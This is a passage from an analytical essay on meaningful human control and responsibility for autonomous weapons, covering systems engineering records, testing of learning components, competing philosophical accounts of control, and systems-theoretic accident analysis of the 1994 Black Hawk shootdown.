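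The equipment's log shows that the image took 0.4 seconds, the operator 5.1, the command 0.3 and the turn 1.8, for a total of 7.6 seconds. If the operator had met the three-second limit, the missile would have turned away with time to spare, so investigators who read only the log would blame the operator. Investigators who read the other records can trace the limit from the log to the requirement, then to the trial, and then to the condition that operators watch one drone. The change form shows who removed that condition and what they wrote when they did so.

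If the records had been different, investigators would have questioned different people. If the image had taken 2.5 seconds, they would have asked the video supplier what had changed since the test. If every part had met its limit and the cyclist had appeared only four seconds before impact, the system would have performed as its designers promised, and investigators would have turned to whoever accepted six seconds as good enough. A missing test report is also evidence, because someone was responsible for producing it.

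Of the four kinds of responsibility, the file is strong evidence about roles and causes, but weaker evidence about moral blame. It shows that the human factors lead had a duty to check the change and did not check it. It does not show whether the lead understood the danger, had too many other forms to complete that afternoon, or had warned a superior who ignored the warning. Investigators would have to interview people to find out. A named owner is also an obvious scapegoat, and an organisation that wants one can make a junior employee the owner of a risk without giving them the power to reduce it.

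### Systems that nobody designed as a whole

Now suppose the army sends the abort command through a battalion network, a leased satellite and an ally's relay station. Each has its own budget, purpose and owner, who can update it without asking the drone unit. Engineers call this a system of systems. An otherwise harmless update to the relay station could delay the command by two seconds and break the six-second requirement, even if every owner met their own specification.

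Engineers classify systems of systems by how much central authority they have. In a directed system of systems, one manager controls all the members. In an acknowledged one, a manager has recognised goals and some resources, but the members keep their independence. Members of a collaborative one cooperate voluntarily, and a virtual one has neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose. The less central authority there is, the harder it is to find anyone who could have prevented a failure.

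The Europa rocket shows the danger of looser management. Several European governments built its stages, and the organisation in charge could neither award contracts nor direct the technical work. Governments also restricted access to the data needed to fit the stages together. According to Johnson, every flight with more than one working stage failed, and all but one of those failures came from problems at the connections.

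Watson reproduces a framework that treats building defence systems of systems as a separate kind of engineering. The framework advises programmes to develop these systems gradually, to reassess their goals as circumstances change and to give the owners of member systems a stake in the result. It also warns that money and staff usually belong to separate project offices. For the abort requirement, an army could put one office in charge of the full six seconds and let it ground the missiles whenever an update uses up the margin. If no such office exists, investigators can still ask who connected the systems and let the unit depend on them, though that will not help much when a lieutenant improvises the connection during a battle.

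### Components that keep learning

Testers assume that the system they tested is the one operators will use. Software made this assumption less certain, because programmers can change it more easily than hardware. When the U.S. Air Force reviewed its experience with BUIC III, a backup for SAGE, it listed formal control of changes to computer programs among the requirements that were new to the project. A component that learns in service weakens the assumption further, because its behaviour can change without anyone requesting a change.

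Programmes can avoid this by letting the component learn only in the workshop. Engineers freeze its numerical weights, give that version a number and treat it as part of the baseline. The retesting rule in Directive 3000.09 is consistent with this approach.

However, retesting takes many trials. Suppose the drones' software highlights people on the screen, and the requirement allows it to miss at most one person in 1,000. If it missed exactly one in 1,000, the chance of no misses in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the software meets the requirement. Strictly, they must start again after each retraining, because success with the old weights does not guarantee success with the new ones. A team that retrains the software every week will be tempted to run a much smaller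 test and assume that little has changed.

A system's surroundings can change even when its weights are fixed. Software trained on summer images, for example, may miss people in winter clothes. One of Watson's principles is that engineers' understanding of a system decays during operation unless someone maintains it. Umbrello and van de Poel likewise want value sensitive design to continue through the whole life cycle, so that designers monitor a learning system in use and redesign it if it stops serving the values they built into it.

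These practices narrow Matthias's responsibility gap. Even if nobody can predict everything a learning machine will do, someone decides to release each version, knowing how much testing it has had. That person can answer for taking the risk. It is much less clear whether they can also answer for a particular mistake that no reasonable test would have revealed.

### Do projects that use systems engineering do better?

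Umbrello cites a survey as evidence that the discipline works. He says it demonstrated a "direct, proportional relationship" between systems engineering and project performance. For that survey, *The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study*, Elm and Goldenson (2012) analysed 148 usable responses, each about one project. Most came from American defence companies, and the median contract was worth $50.5 million. They measured systems engineering by asking 82 questions about 51 kinds of work product, such as requirements lists, test criteria and records of design choices. They measured performance by cost, schedule and satisfaction of technical requirements, and then divided the projects into thirds on each scale.

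Of the projects that did the least systems engineering, 15 per cent reached the top performance group, compared with 24 per cent of the middle third and 57 per cent of those that did the most. The difference was larger on difficult projects, where the share rose from 8 to 62 per cent, than on easier ones, where it rose from 23 to 52 per cent.

Elm and Goldenson summarise the relationship with a statistic called gamma. Take every pair of projects that fall into different groups on both scales. Let P be the number of pairs in which the project with more systems engineering also performed better, and Q the number in which it performed worse. Then

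gamma = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

and its value here is 0.49. In other words, the project with more systems engineering did better in about three pairs out of four. Planning, requirements work and verification had some of the strongest links with performance, while risk management had one of the weakest, at 0.21.

This is a strong association for a survey, but it is not "proportional", because the groups only rank the projects and do not show how much more one did than another. The association also does not prove that systems engineering caused the success. Good managers may both keep good records and deliver on time, and a project in trouble may stop updating its documents. Prior experience was also associated with better performance (gamma = 0.36). The respondents were not a random sample, and they reported on both the engineering and the results, so an optimistic respondent could have inflated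 both. The typical project in the survey did better than planned, which suggests that companies may have preferred to report their successes. Elm and Goldenson argue that such a bias would do no harm if it affected all projects alike, but nobody can check whether it did.

The larger limitation for military responsibility is that they measured performance by schedule, budget and whether requirements were met. A missile programme could do well on all three and rank among the best performers even if its requirements gave operators too little time to save the cyclist.

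## How can people control an autonomous weapon through planning and design?

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013, when Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 called for such control "over individual attacks". The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) objects that, on a strict reading, this demand amounts to an unstated ban. Requiring a person to direct or approve each attack would rule out every weapon that selects its own targets, as well as many of the anti-missile defences that armed forces already use. The United Nations expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which still leaves open what people must control and when.

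Umbrello argues that people can control an autonomous weapon through decisions they make before an attack. He examines these decisions at two levels of abstraction. The operational level covers how an armed force plans and carries out attacks, and the design level covers how engineers make a weapon respond to human reasons.

### A bombing raid planned in advance

Umbrello illustrates the operational level with a case that the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof describes in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Ekelhof drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. In this case, an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that use GPS to steer themselves to a set of coordinates.

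Planning begins long before take-off. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO's member states first set the political aims of a campaign and approve broad sets of targets. A commander turns those aims into military tasks. Staff then analyse, check, nominate and rank particular targets before deciding which weapon suits each one, a step known as weaponeering. By one estimate, intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting.

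Before the flight, the pilot receives a package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, the intended points of impact, an estimate of the harm to civilians, a weapons recommendation and a weather forecast. In this case the estimated harm is low, as long as the crew takes the precautions in the plan. The mission then follows six steps.

| Step | What the pilot does | What other people or machines contribute |
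|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound | Planners supplied the coordinates |
| Fix | Relies on the aircraft's systems and does not look for the compound | Staff approved it as a lawful target before take-off |
| Track | Continues towards the release area | The compound cannot move, so there is little to update |
| Target | Loads the coordinates and the angle and speed of impact | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander checked the target |
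| Engage | Presses the release switch | A computer suggests the moment, and the bomb steers itself |
| Assess | Reports what is visible, which may be very little | Others may have to collect more evidence later |

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or works out whether the attack is lawful. Article 36 has argued that someone who presses a button when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. One could reply that the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb should do to it. Ekelhof thinks a better question may be whether the military organisation controls its critical targeting decisions. On this view, many people share control, and releasing the weapon is only one part of it.

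Umbrello infers that a machine in the pilot's place would be under the same constraints, so replacing pilots in such missions looks harmless. But people chose the compound in this case, so a machine that flew the F-16 and released the bomb would not be selecting a target and would not count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The case shows that having a person release the bomb adds little control when others have chosen the target, but not that planners control a weapon that selects its own target.

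Ekelhof contrasts this kind of mission with dynamic targeting, in which forces attack targets that they did not expect or did not find in time to plan for. The pilot may start with only an area and a time, and learn about each target in flight, sometimes without knowing what it is. Using autonomous weapons that search for targets is more like these missions than like the raid on the compound.

### Tracking and tracing

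The design level comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who set two conditions for meaningful human control.

- **Tracking.** The system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate people from the effects.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have, and (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them morally answerable for those effects because of their role.

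Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present these two conditions as necessary for meaningful human control. Umbrello treats meeting both as sufficient too.

The reasons in the tracking condition can be immediate, such as an operator's intention to call off a strike because new intelligence has arrived, or long-term, such as a state's intention that its weapons never fire on surrendering soldiers. A remotely controlled drone responds well to the pilot's immediate intentions, but it would also fire on surrendering soldiers if the pilot decided to. A weapon that could recognise a surrender and hold its fire would respond to the state's intention as well. For this reason, Umbrello thinks better automation can increase human control, even if it leaves the operator with less to do.

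Reasons can also conflict. A commander may want to strike before a convoy escapes, while a legal adviser wants to wait until a school has emptied. The tracking condition requires the weapon to respond to the relevant reasons but does not rank them, so someone has to decide which take priority before the weapon can act on them.

A kill switch does not satisfy either condition by itself. Suppose a commander watches an autonomous weapon on a screen and can stop it at any time. The switch only makes the weapon responsive to the intention to stop. If soldiers surrender and the commander does not notice within the few seconds available, the weapon still attacks them and so fails to track the most important reason in the situation. A commander who cannot tell why the weapon picks its targets may also be unable to foresee what it will do next, in which case the commander does not meet part (a) of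 the tracing condition. A designer might meet it instead, but not because of the switch. Umbrello also accepts that a weapon nobody can stop after launch could, in principle, meet both conditions.

### How the two levels depend on each other

Foreseeing the effects of using an autonomous weapon in a particular town requires knowledge of both the software and the town. The designer may understand only the software, and the planner may know only the town. Umbrello proposes joining design and planning so that each supplies the knowledge the other lacks.

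Suppose planners want a weapon to attack armoured vehicles on a road that ambulances also use. They tell the designers about the ambulances and the rules that protect them. The designers build and test software to recognise ambulances, and tell the planners that it often fails in fog. The planners then rule out using the weapon in fog. Without this exchange, the designers might deliver a weapon that the planners cannot lawfully use on that road, or the planners might approve an attack in fog that seems lawful but kills an ambulance crew. Umbrello therefore wants planners to sit on design teams, and he opposes developing and marketing such weapons as stand-alone products.

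His argument that "full" autonomy is unproblematic can be set out as follows.

1. A weapon is under meaningful human control if it meets the tracking and tracing conditions.
2. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement after activation, but people still decide its mission, its area and the harm they will accept, as they do for soldiers.
3. Within those limits, planners and designers can make the weapon respond to the relevant moral reasons, even if nobody can intervene during the attack.
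4. Some of these planners and designers can understand the weapon's possible effects and their own answerability for them.
5. A fully autonomous weapon can therefore be under meaningful human control.
6. The objection to full autonomy is that it removes such control and so leaves a responsibility gap.
7. Full autonomy is therefore not objectionable in itself on that ground.

The argument shows at most that control is possible. Umbrello says he is not advocating the development of these weapons, and he allows that other objections, such as that they violate human dignity, may still be convincing. But he later states in his thesis that once the two levels are joined, fully autonomous aircraft "de facto" fall under meaningful human control, as though the conditions had already been met.

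The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about engineering. Umbrello's example of a machine that already responds to long-term reasons is the Reaper drone, which can take off, land and navigate without a human operator, but recognising a surrender is far harder than those tasks.

### Civilian deaths within and beyond the plan

Umbrello tests his account on the case critics raise most often, an autonomous weapon that kills civilians. Suppose planners approve an attack on an ammunition depot and accept that up to two civilians may die.

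If the weapon kills one civilian inside the planned area, Umbrello would trace the death to the briefing and to the people who approved the estimate, rather than treat it as a malfunction. He holds that the killing is not wrong in itself as long as those people followed the existing norms of proportionality, which forbid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

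If the weapon kills nine civilians in the same area, it has departed from its planners' intentions, which Umbrello calls "technical recalcitrance". Investigators should then ask whether its designers made it as responsive as possible to those intentions. If they did not, the weapon was not under meaningful human control, planners should not have had it as an option, and its use was unlawful. In the published article, Umbrello writes that such a weapon "was under" control. This must be a slip, because the conclusion follows only if the weapon "was not" under control, and Umbrello uses the negative in the thesis.

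The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether people had control. The weapon might have caused the single death because it misidentified a farmhouse as the depot, a serious failure even though the total stayed under two. The nine people might have died because a bus stopped beside the depot after launch, even though the weapon hit the target its planners intended. Investigators would need to find out how each person died before saying whether planning, design or neither was at fault.

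The case of nine deaths also raises a problem about responsibility. If no one controls a badly designed weapon, and people are responsible only for what they control, then the responsibility gap returns when the victims' families most want an answer. Umbrello could reply that the tracking condition requires proof of responsiveness, so whoever deployed an unproven weapon can be held responsible for deploying it. This reply works when someone has been careless, but, as with software that learns, it does not cover mistakes that no reasonable test would have revealed.

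### Does a limit control what happens inside it?

Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) begin *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* with wooden throwing spears about 300,000 years old from Schöningen in Germany. They treat the spears as an early example of both human control over a tool and a tool that can escape control, because the thrower can no longer influence a spear enough once it is in the air. Unlike a spear, an autonomous weapon can choose among targets after launch, so the person who launches it may not know which object it will hit.

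The philosopher Linda Eggert argues that control before activation does not show that control afterwards is unnecessary. Even if people program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, the machine selects the individuals later, and it may be unclear why it picked one person rather than another.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, the psychologist Jan Maarten Schraagen replies to Eggert by comparing machine autonomy to the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. Simon held that people reason within a simplified model of the world because the real one is too complex for them. Schraagen argues that machines likewise act autonomously only within a simplified model and under limits that people set. He separates "mission autonomy", which covers what a weapon should do and under what constraints, from "platform autonomy", its capacity to select and attack targets within those constraints. Human control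 and machine autonomy can coexist because people decide the mission. If a weapon chooses targets in a way its users cannot account for, it was not tested adequately and commanders should refuse to use it. Schraagen also asks why anyone would want control over a Harpy after launch unless they distrusted its target criteria or its testing.

One objection is that circumstances can change after launch. A newer version of Harpy can search for up to nine hours, during which the enemy could move a radar next to a hospital. The attack could then be wrong even if the criteria and tests were faultless. Schraagen's reply also depends heavily on testing, but the same chapter warns of the gap between demonstrations and the real world, and cites the view that war destroys the conditions in which AI works well.

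Wood gives the fullest defence of limits set in advance. He adopts a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. They can limit what the hardware can do, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. They can choose when and where to use the weapon. They can also set the conditions for an attack, for example by requiring several sensors to agree or by listing markings that identify what the weapon must never strike.

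Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell a tank from a car, but it cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A competent user would keep it away from building sites, and on farmland would launch it only at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers are not. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, he maintains that the user had control, just as a soldier controls a grenade thrown into a building from which the enemy is firing, even though civilians might be inside. He calls such weapons "will-extending" because they carry out what a person has decided to do. The user must know the weapon well enough to foresee its likely effects, and Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field.

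A little arithmetic shows how much limits can achieve. Suppose the weapon wrongly attacks 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles it encounters, and each encounter is independent of the others. If n civilian vehicles cross the area, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

With fifty vehicles the chance is about 64 per cent. If planners choose an hour when only five are likely to pass, it falls to about 10 per cent, and if designers also halve the error rate, it falls to about 5 per cent. Planners control the number of encounters and designers control the error rate, so there is good reason to join Umbrello's two levels. But at launch the number of encounters is only a forecast. If fifty vehicles arrive instead of five, the risk rises again, and by then nobody can reduce it.

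Limits therefore give people control over a risk rather than over each attack. Wood comes close to saying this when he writes that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the weapon but not where the bullets land. That person would deserve blame for recklessness, so control over a risk can be enough for moral responsibility. It also follows that a weapon can be under meaningful human control, in Wood's sense, while its user is doing something terrible with it, so a regulator who wants to protect civilians would have to require more than that kind of control.

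Wood also rejects the tracking condition. He imagines setting his office thermostat, then forgetting that a visiting colleague has an illness that makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to the illness, but it is still under his control, and the fault lies in his memory. He adds that international law has never required weapons to respond to moral reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply if the condition applies to the whole sociotechnical system, as Umbrello reads it. That system includes the forgetful owner, and it failed to respond to the colleague's illness. The weapon then need not recognise every moral reason itself, as long as someone else in the system can recognise the reason and act on it in time. Once a launched weapon can no longer be recalled, however, only the weapon itself can respond to new reasons.

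### Rules graded by weapon and setting

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think that limits alone are rarely enough. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they criticise the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which treats control at the planning stage as sufficient. That may work for known targets on a well-mapped site, but in a changing situation with civilians present, they argue, it leaves a state with a duty to protect those civilians but without the ability to do so.

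The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines a commander as controlling an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without that order. To claim such control, a commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one in the plan. That confidence declines as the situation becomes more crowded and less predictable. After a disaster, the commander could then plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it.

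Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three purposes: to catch a weapon's errors before they harm civilians, to keep someone criminally responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. How much control these purposes require depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which Umbrello also uses, and propose a rule for each level.

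| Level | Division of work | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them | Targets planned in advance, or people and crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as some deserts |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Purely defensive weapons used against objects, such as incoming missiles |
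| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Only if the limits are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets |

States would have to agree on every exception to the default. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as long searches, learned behaviour or swarming, would count in favour of levels 1 and 2.

The British Brimstone missile shows where Amoroso and Tamburrini draw the line at level 5. If an operator fires several missiles at a particular line of enemy tanks and the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same one, they regard the operator as having chosen the targets. In another mode, Brimstone searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn. The operator must believe the box contains valid targets but has not picked them out, so Amoroso and Tamburrini think the missile makes the decision, though they call this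 a borderline case. The Royal Air Force found an early version that worked only in this mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and asked for laser guidance so that a person could select the target.

Wood's best reply is that armed forces already use anti-tank mines and long-range artillery without seeing exactly what each one will hit. He argues that they should take more precautions when the distance or delay is greater. Since Amoroso and Tamburrini accept very tight limits and Wood insists on narrow ones, they disagree less about whether limits can amount to control than about how tight the limits must be and who sets them. Wood trusts competent users to set them in good faith, while Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on them beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini's caution is reasonable when an error could kill many people, but a human approval step protects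 civilians only if the person has enough time and information to refuse. They acknowledge that faster weapons could reduce supervision to a formality, and they ask for training and for machines that can explain their choices.

Umbrello concedes that planning may not provide enough control over ground weapons, which operate close to their targets and meet situations that nobody planned for. He suggests making them responsive to a commander who is nearby or monitoring the mission. If that commander can step in, the weapon operates at level 4 and is no longer fully autonomous in his sense. If the commander can only watch, control still depends on planning, which may not be enough.

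The exception also applies to more weapons than Umbrello suggests, because the difficulty comes from changing surroundings rather than from operating on the ground. Harpy flies, but its surroundings may change for hours while it searches. South Korea's Super aEgis II is a gun on the ground, but it watches a demilitarised zone where civilians are not supposed to be. If Umbrello excludes every weapon that searches in a changing environment, his account applies mainly to attacks on fixed targets, such as the compound in the F-16 example, where autonomy in selecting targets matters least.

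His more modest conclusion, that a ban should distinguish types of weapon instead of prohibiting all autonomy, is still plausible. He worries that manufacturers could evade a ban whose categories are very specific. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would prevent this by requiring a high level of human control for any weapon not on the list of exceptions.

Schraagen describes a proposal by the engineer Mary Cummings to certify weapons for use against moving and unexpected targets only if rigorous tests show that they do better than people in similar circumstances. If the tests were realistic, certification could save civilian lives, but it would not determine who is responsible for the remaining mistakes.

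### Can an organisation have control that no member has?

In one sense, many people can clearly share control of a system. A crew can take a large ship safely into harbour even though no sailor could navigate, steer and run the engines alone. Ekelhof's account of targeting describes shared control of this kind. Schraagen sees a benefit in it, because it prevents any one malicious person from having control.

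The tracing condition is stricter because it requires at least one person who understands what the weapon will do. Suppose a tester knows that a weapon's software mistakes buses for troop carriers in heavy rain, a planner knows that buses use the road near the target, and a forecaster knows that a storm is coming. Together they have every fact needed to foresee an attack on a bus, but none of them knows enough to foresee it. An organisation can therefore direct a weapon even though nobody in it has the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

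How strict the condition is then depends on the meaning of "in a position to understand". Almost every operation will meet the condition if the phrase covers any commander who could have telephoned all three colleagues, but many will not if the information must have reached one person in time and in a usable form. The stricter reading serves the purpose of the condition better because it gives armed forces a reason to bring the information together. They could, for instance, require one named officer to read the test results, the target file and the forecast before authorising the launch.

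NATO's targeting process is already meant to connect each target to the goals of the campaign, but the connection can weaken. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in daily routine may slip into "blind target servicing". Umbrello quotes Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, who argue that control also requires institutions that oversee a weapon's behaviour and check it against human values. Umbrello thinks his operational level provides this oversight, though he admits that gaps remain once a weapon is in the field. Oversight is also weak when planners review their own plan, because they are likely to repeat the assumptions they made when they wrote it.

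### Planners who rely on machines

Umbrello and Wood assume that people form their intentions first and then use a weapon to carry them out. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz rejects this view of weapons as neutral tools. She argues that military technologies also shape what people want to do, what they notice and what they regard as a reasonable choice.

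Schwarz mainly discusses systems in which AI finds possible targets and a person remains involved. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let the crews of ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. Its software presents "objects of interest", from which an operator chooses. Schwarz argues that such systems limit moral judgement because the interface directs the operator's attention, the operator cannot follow how the software reached its results, and there is little time to think. The operator can therefore make the final choice without being able to exercise much moral agency.

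This is a basic challenge to the tracking condition. If software influences which targets planners consider and how quickly they expect to strike, even a weapon that responds perfectly to the planners' reasons is responding partly to reasons that another machine helped produce. Planning is then no longer an independent human check on the weapon.

Wood recognises part of this danger. He calls decision-support systems "will-offloading" when people defer to their recommendations, and warns that they may do at least as much harm as autonomous weapons. He thinks users of autonomous weapons are in a better position because they have to consider the targets, the bystanders and the limits before launch. But the officer who sends an anti-tank weapon into a valley at night may have learned from a decision-support system that the valley contains tanks and no farmers. The weapon would then extend the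 officer's will, but the officer would already have handed part of the judgement to a machine.

Ekelhof is more hopeful, suggesting that autonomous technologies could increase human control by giving planners a better understanding of the area. This is compatible with Schwarz's argument that machines can weaken human judgement, because the effect need not be equally strong everywhere. A planner with two days and a second source of intelligence can question a list of targets more thoroughly than an operator with ten seconds. But much of that advantage is lost if the armed force uses the software to approve more strikes in the same two days.

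## How are the causes of a military accident traced through a whole system?

Planners and designers who share control of a weapon can also share in causing an accident with it. How far investigators look for such people depends on how they model accidents. The traditional model is a chain of events, each of which had to happen for the next to follow.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses two DC-10 accidents to show what can happen when an investigation stops too early. In June 1972 a cargo door opened on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, traced the accident to a baggage handler who had closed the door badly, and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. Federal investigators had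 recommended changing the aircraft's design, because the door could look shut when it was not and the cockpit warning could fail. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, the cabin floor collapsed, and 346 people died.

A chain of causes has no natural beginning, since an investigator can always ask what came before. Investigators tend to stop at an event that looks familiar, breaks a rule, has a known remedy or would not embarrass anyone important. They also stop when they run out of information, which often happens when the chain reaches a person. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, suggested that investigators so often name operators as the cause because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human. An engineer can cut open a cracked bolt to find the flaw, but a decision depends on what someone saw, expected and had learned over many years,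 and that person may be dead or have good reason to keep quiet.

Even when investigators agree on the events in an accident, they must choose how to link them. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, asked to approach by way of a radio beacon named Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the pilot's entry. For example, the pilot was in a hurry, nobody cross-checked the entry, the printed chart labelled Rozo "R" while the computer required the full name, and no international standard required the two to match. All seven can be true at once, so an investigator who selects one also decides who will look responsible.

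### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from the premise that safety is an emergent property. An engineer can measure how reliable a valve is, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. STAMP therefore treats an accident as a failure to control how the parts behave together, and it uses three concepts.

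- A **safety constraint** is a limit that the system must stay within, such as "pilots must be able to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones".
- The **control structure** is the hierarchy of controllers, commands and feedback that is meant to keep the system within its limits. Commands go down and reports come back up. One branch covers the development of the system and another covers its use.
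- A **process model** is a controller's picture of whatever it controls, including its present state and how that state can change. A thermostat needs little more than the current temperature and the desired one. A pilot's process model is a mental picture of who is in the sky.

According to Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, a controller needs a goal, the ability to affect the process, an adequate model of it, and enough feedback to keep the model accurate. The commander of the drone unit described earlier had the first two, but received no reports of misidentified vehicles and so took a rising number of strikes as a sign of success.

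These conditions can fail even when every component works as its designers intended. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shut off the engines 40 metres above the planet because it treated sensor noise as a sign of landing. The conditions can also fail gradually. Leveson uses the term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system without matching changes elsewhere. The Ariane 5 rocket, for instance, flew a different path from Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's guidance software.

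### Looking for an accident in advance

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the same model before anyone is hurt. Leveson compares this kind of work to "investigating an accident before it occurs". A team carries out STPA as follows.

1. It names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and turns each hazard into a safety constraint.
2. It draws the control structure, showing who commands what and which reports come back.
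3. It takes each command in turn and works out how that command could be unsafe.
4. It looks for the reasons that could produce each unsafe command, such as a false process model or late feedback, and for reasons why a correct command might have no effect.

The team then changes the design or the organisation to remove those reasons. For the command that diverts the drone unit's missile in flight, the third and fourth steps might produce this table.

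| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The operator does not press "abort" when a cyclist appears | The operator is watching another drone |
| Someone gives it when it creates a hazard | The missile turns towards an occupied house | The screen shows nothing outside the target area |
| It comes too early or too late | The operator presses "abort" after the last safe moment | The video arrives late |
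| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The operator releases the control before the missile has turned | The display confirms that the radio sent the command, not that the missile obeyed |

The first row describes the danger that the human factors lead missed when headquarters asked to give each operator two drones. If the team had kept such a table, it would have had a specific reason to reject "none" on the change form.

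STPA depends on the team's imagination, and it does not produce probabilities. Leveson thinks numerical estimates work badly for software errors and management decisions, which do not fail at a steady rate as hardware may. But a programme with a hundred scenarios and money to fix ten still has to rank them. Analysts also cannot inspect a neural network's process model, so they have to test for each error in it that might affect the network's actions.

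After an accident, investigators can use a procedure called CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP). They begin with the physical events and move up the control structure, asking at each level why the level above allowed the failure.

### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq and banned Iraqi aircraft from the sky above them. On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters entered this no-fly zone. They carried 26 people, including American, British, French and Turkish personnel and Kurdish civilians. The pilots reported to controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directed air traffic in the zone. The helicopters landed at the village of Zakhu, then flew on through a mountain valley towards the town of Irbil.

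Two US Air Force F-15 fighters followed them about an hour later to search the zone for Iraqi aircraft. The lead pilot detected something low and slow on radar and sent it an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically in code. The pilot received no valid answer. The pilot reported the contact, and an AWACS controller replied "clean there", meaning that the controller's radar showed nothing at that position. The pilot then tried a second type of query and received a friendly answer for about a second, then none. When the pilot reported the contact again, a controller said "hits there", which confirmed that something was there but not that it was friendly.

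The lead pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side, and identified the two helicopters as Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. The wingman radioed "tally two". Both pilots fired, killing everyone aboard the helicopters. The encounter lasted about seven minutes, in clear weather.

Leveson, Allen and Storey tried out STAMP on the case in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, and Leveson's book gives a longer version of the analysis. The control structure ran from the president and the defence secretary through the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US commander in Europe to the commander of a multinational task force. Below the task force commander, it divided between an Army centre, which ran the helicopters, and an Air Force headquarters, which ran the fighters and also had tactical control of every aircraft in the zone. The headquarters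 worked through a mission director on the ground and an airborne commander, who sat in the AWACS with the controllers.

| Level | What people there believed | What was true | Constraint that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | No friendly aircraft had entered before them | Two Black Hawks were already in the zone | Identify aircraft correctly and follow the rules of engagement |
| Black Hawk pilots | The AWACS was tracking them | Controllers had lost track of them | Pilots must be able to communicate throughout the zone |
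| AWACS controllers | Helicopters stayed near Zakhu | These two were deep inside the zone | Track all aircraft and warn fighters about friendly ones |
| Airborne commander | The helicopters had landed, and fighter pilots would ask before firing | The helicopters were flying, and the pilots did not ask | Ensure that pilots follow the rules of engagement |
| Army and Air Force headquarters | Everyone had consistent orders and the information they needed | The two services had different orders, and F-15 planners lacked details of the flight | Coordinate flights, equipment and procedures |
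| Task force commander | Coordination was working | It depended on local habits | Check that procedures work in practice |

The F-15 pilots had good reason for their belief. The day's orders listed them as the first aircraft into the zone, and neither the mission director nor the airborne commander told them of any change. The orders mentioned Black Hawk flights without giving times, and the one-page schedule that pilots strap to a knee omitted them. In the pilots' last recognition training, only 5 per cent of the slides showed helicopters. The Army had supplied photographs taken from the ground, and none showed the extra fuel tanks that made these Black Hawks look more like Hinds. When test pilots later flew a similar pass, they could not identify the helicopters or see any of the six American flags on each.

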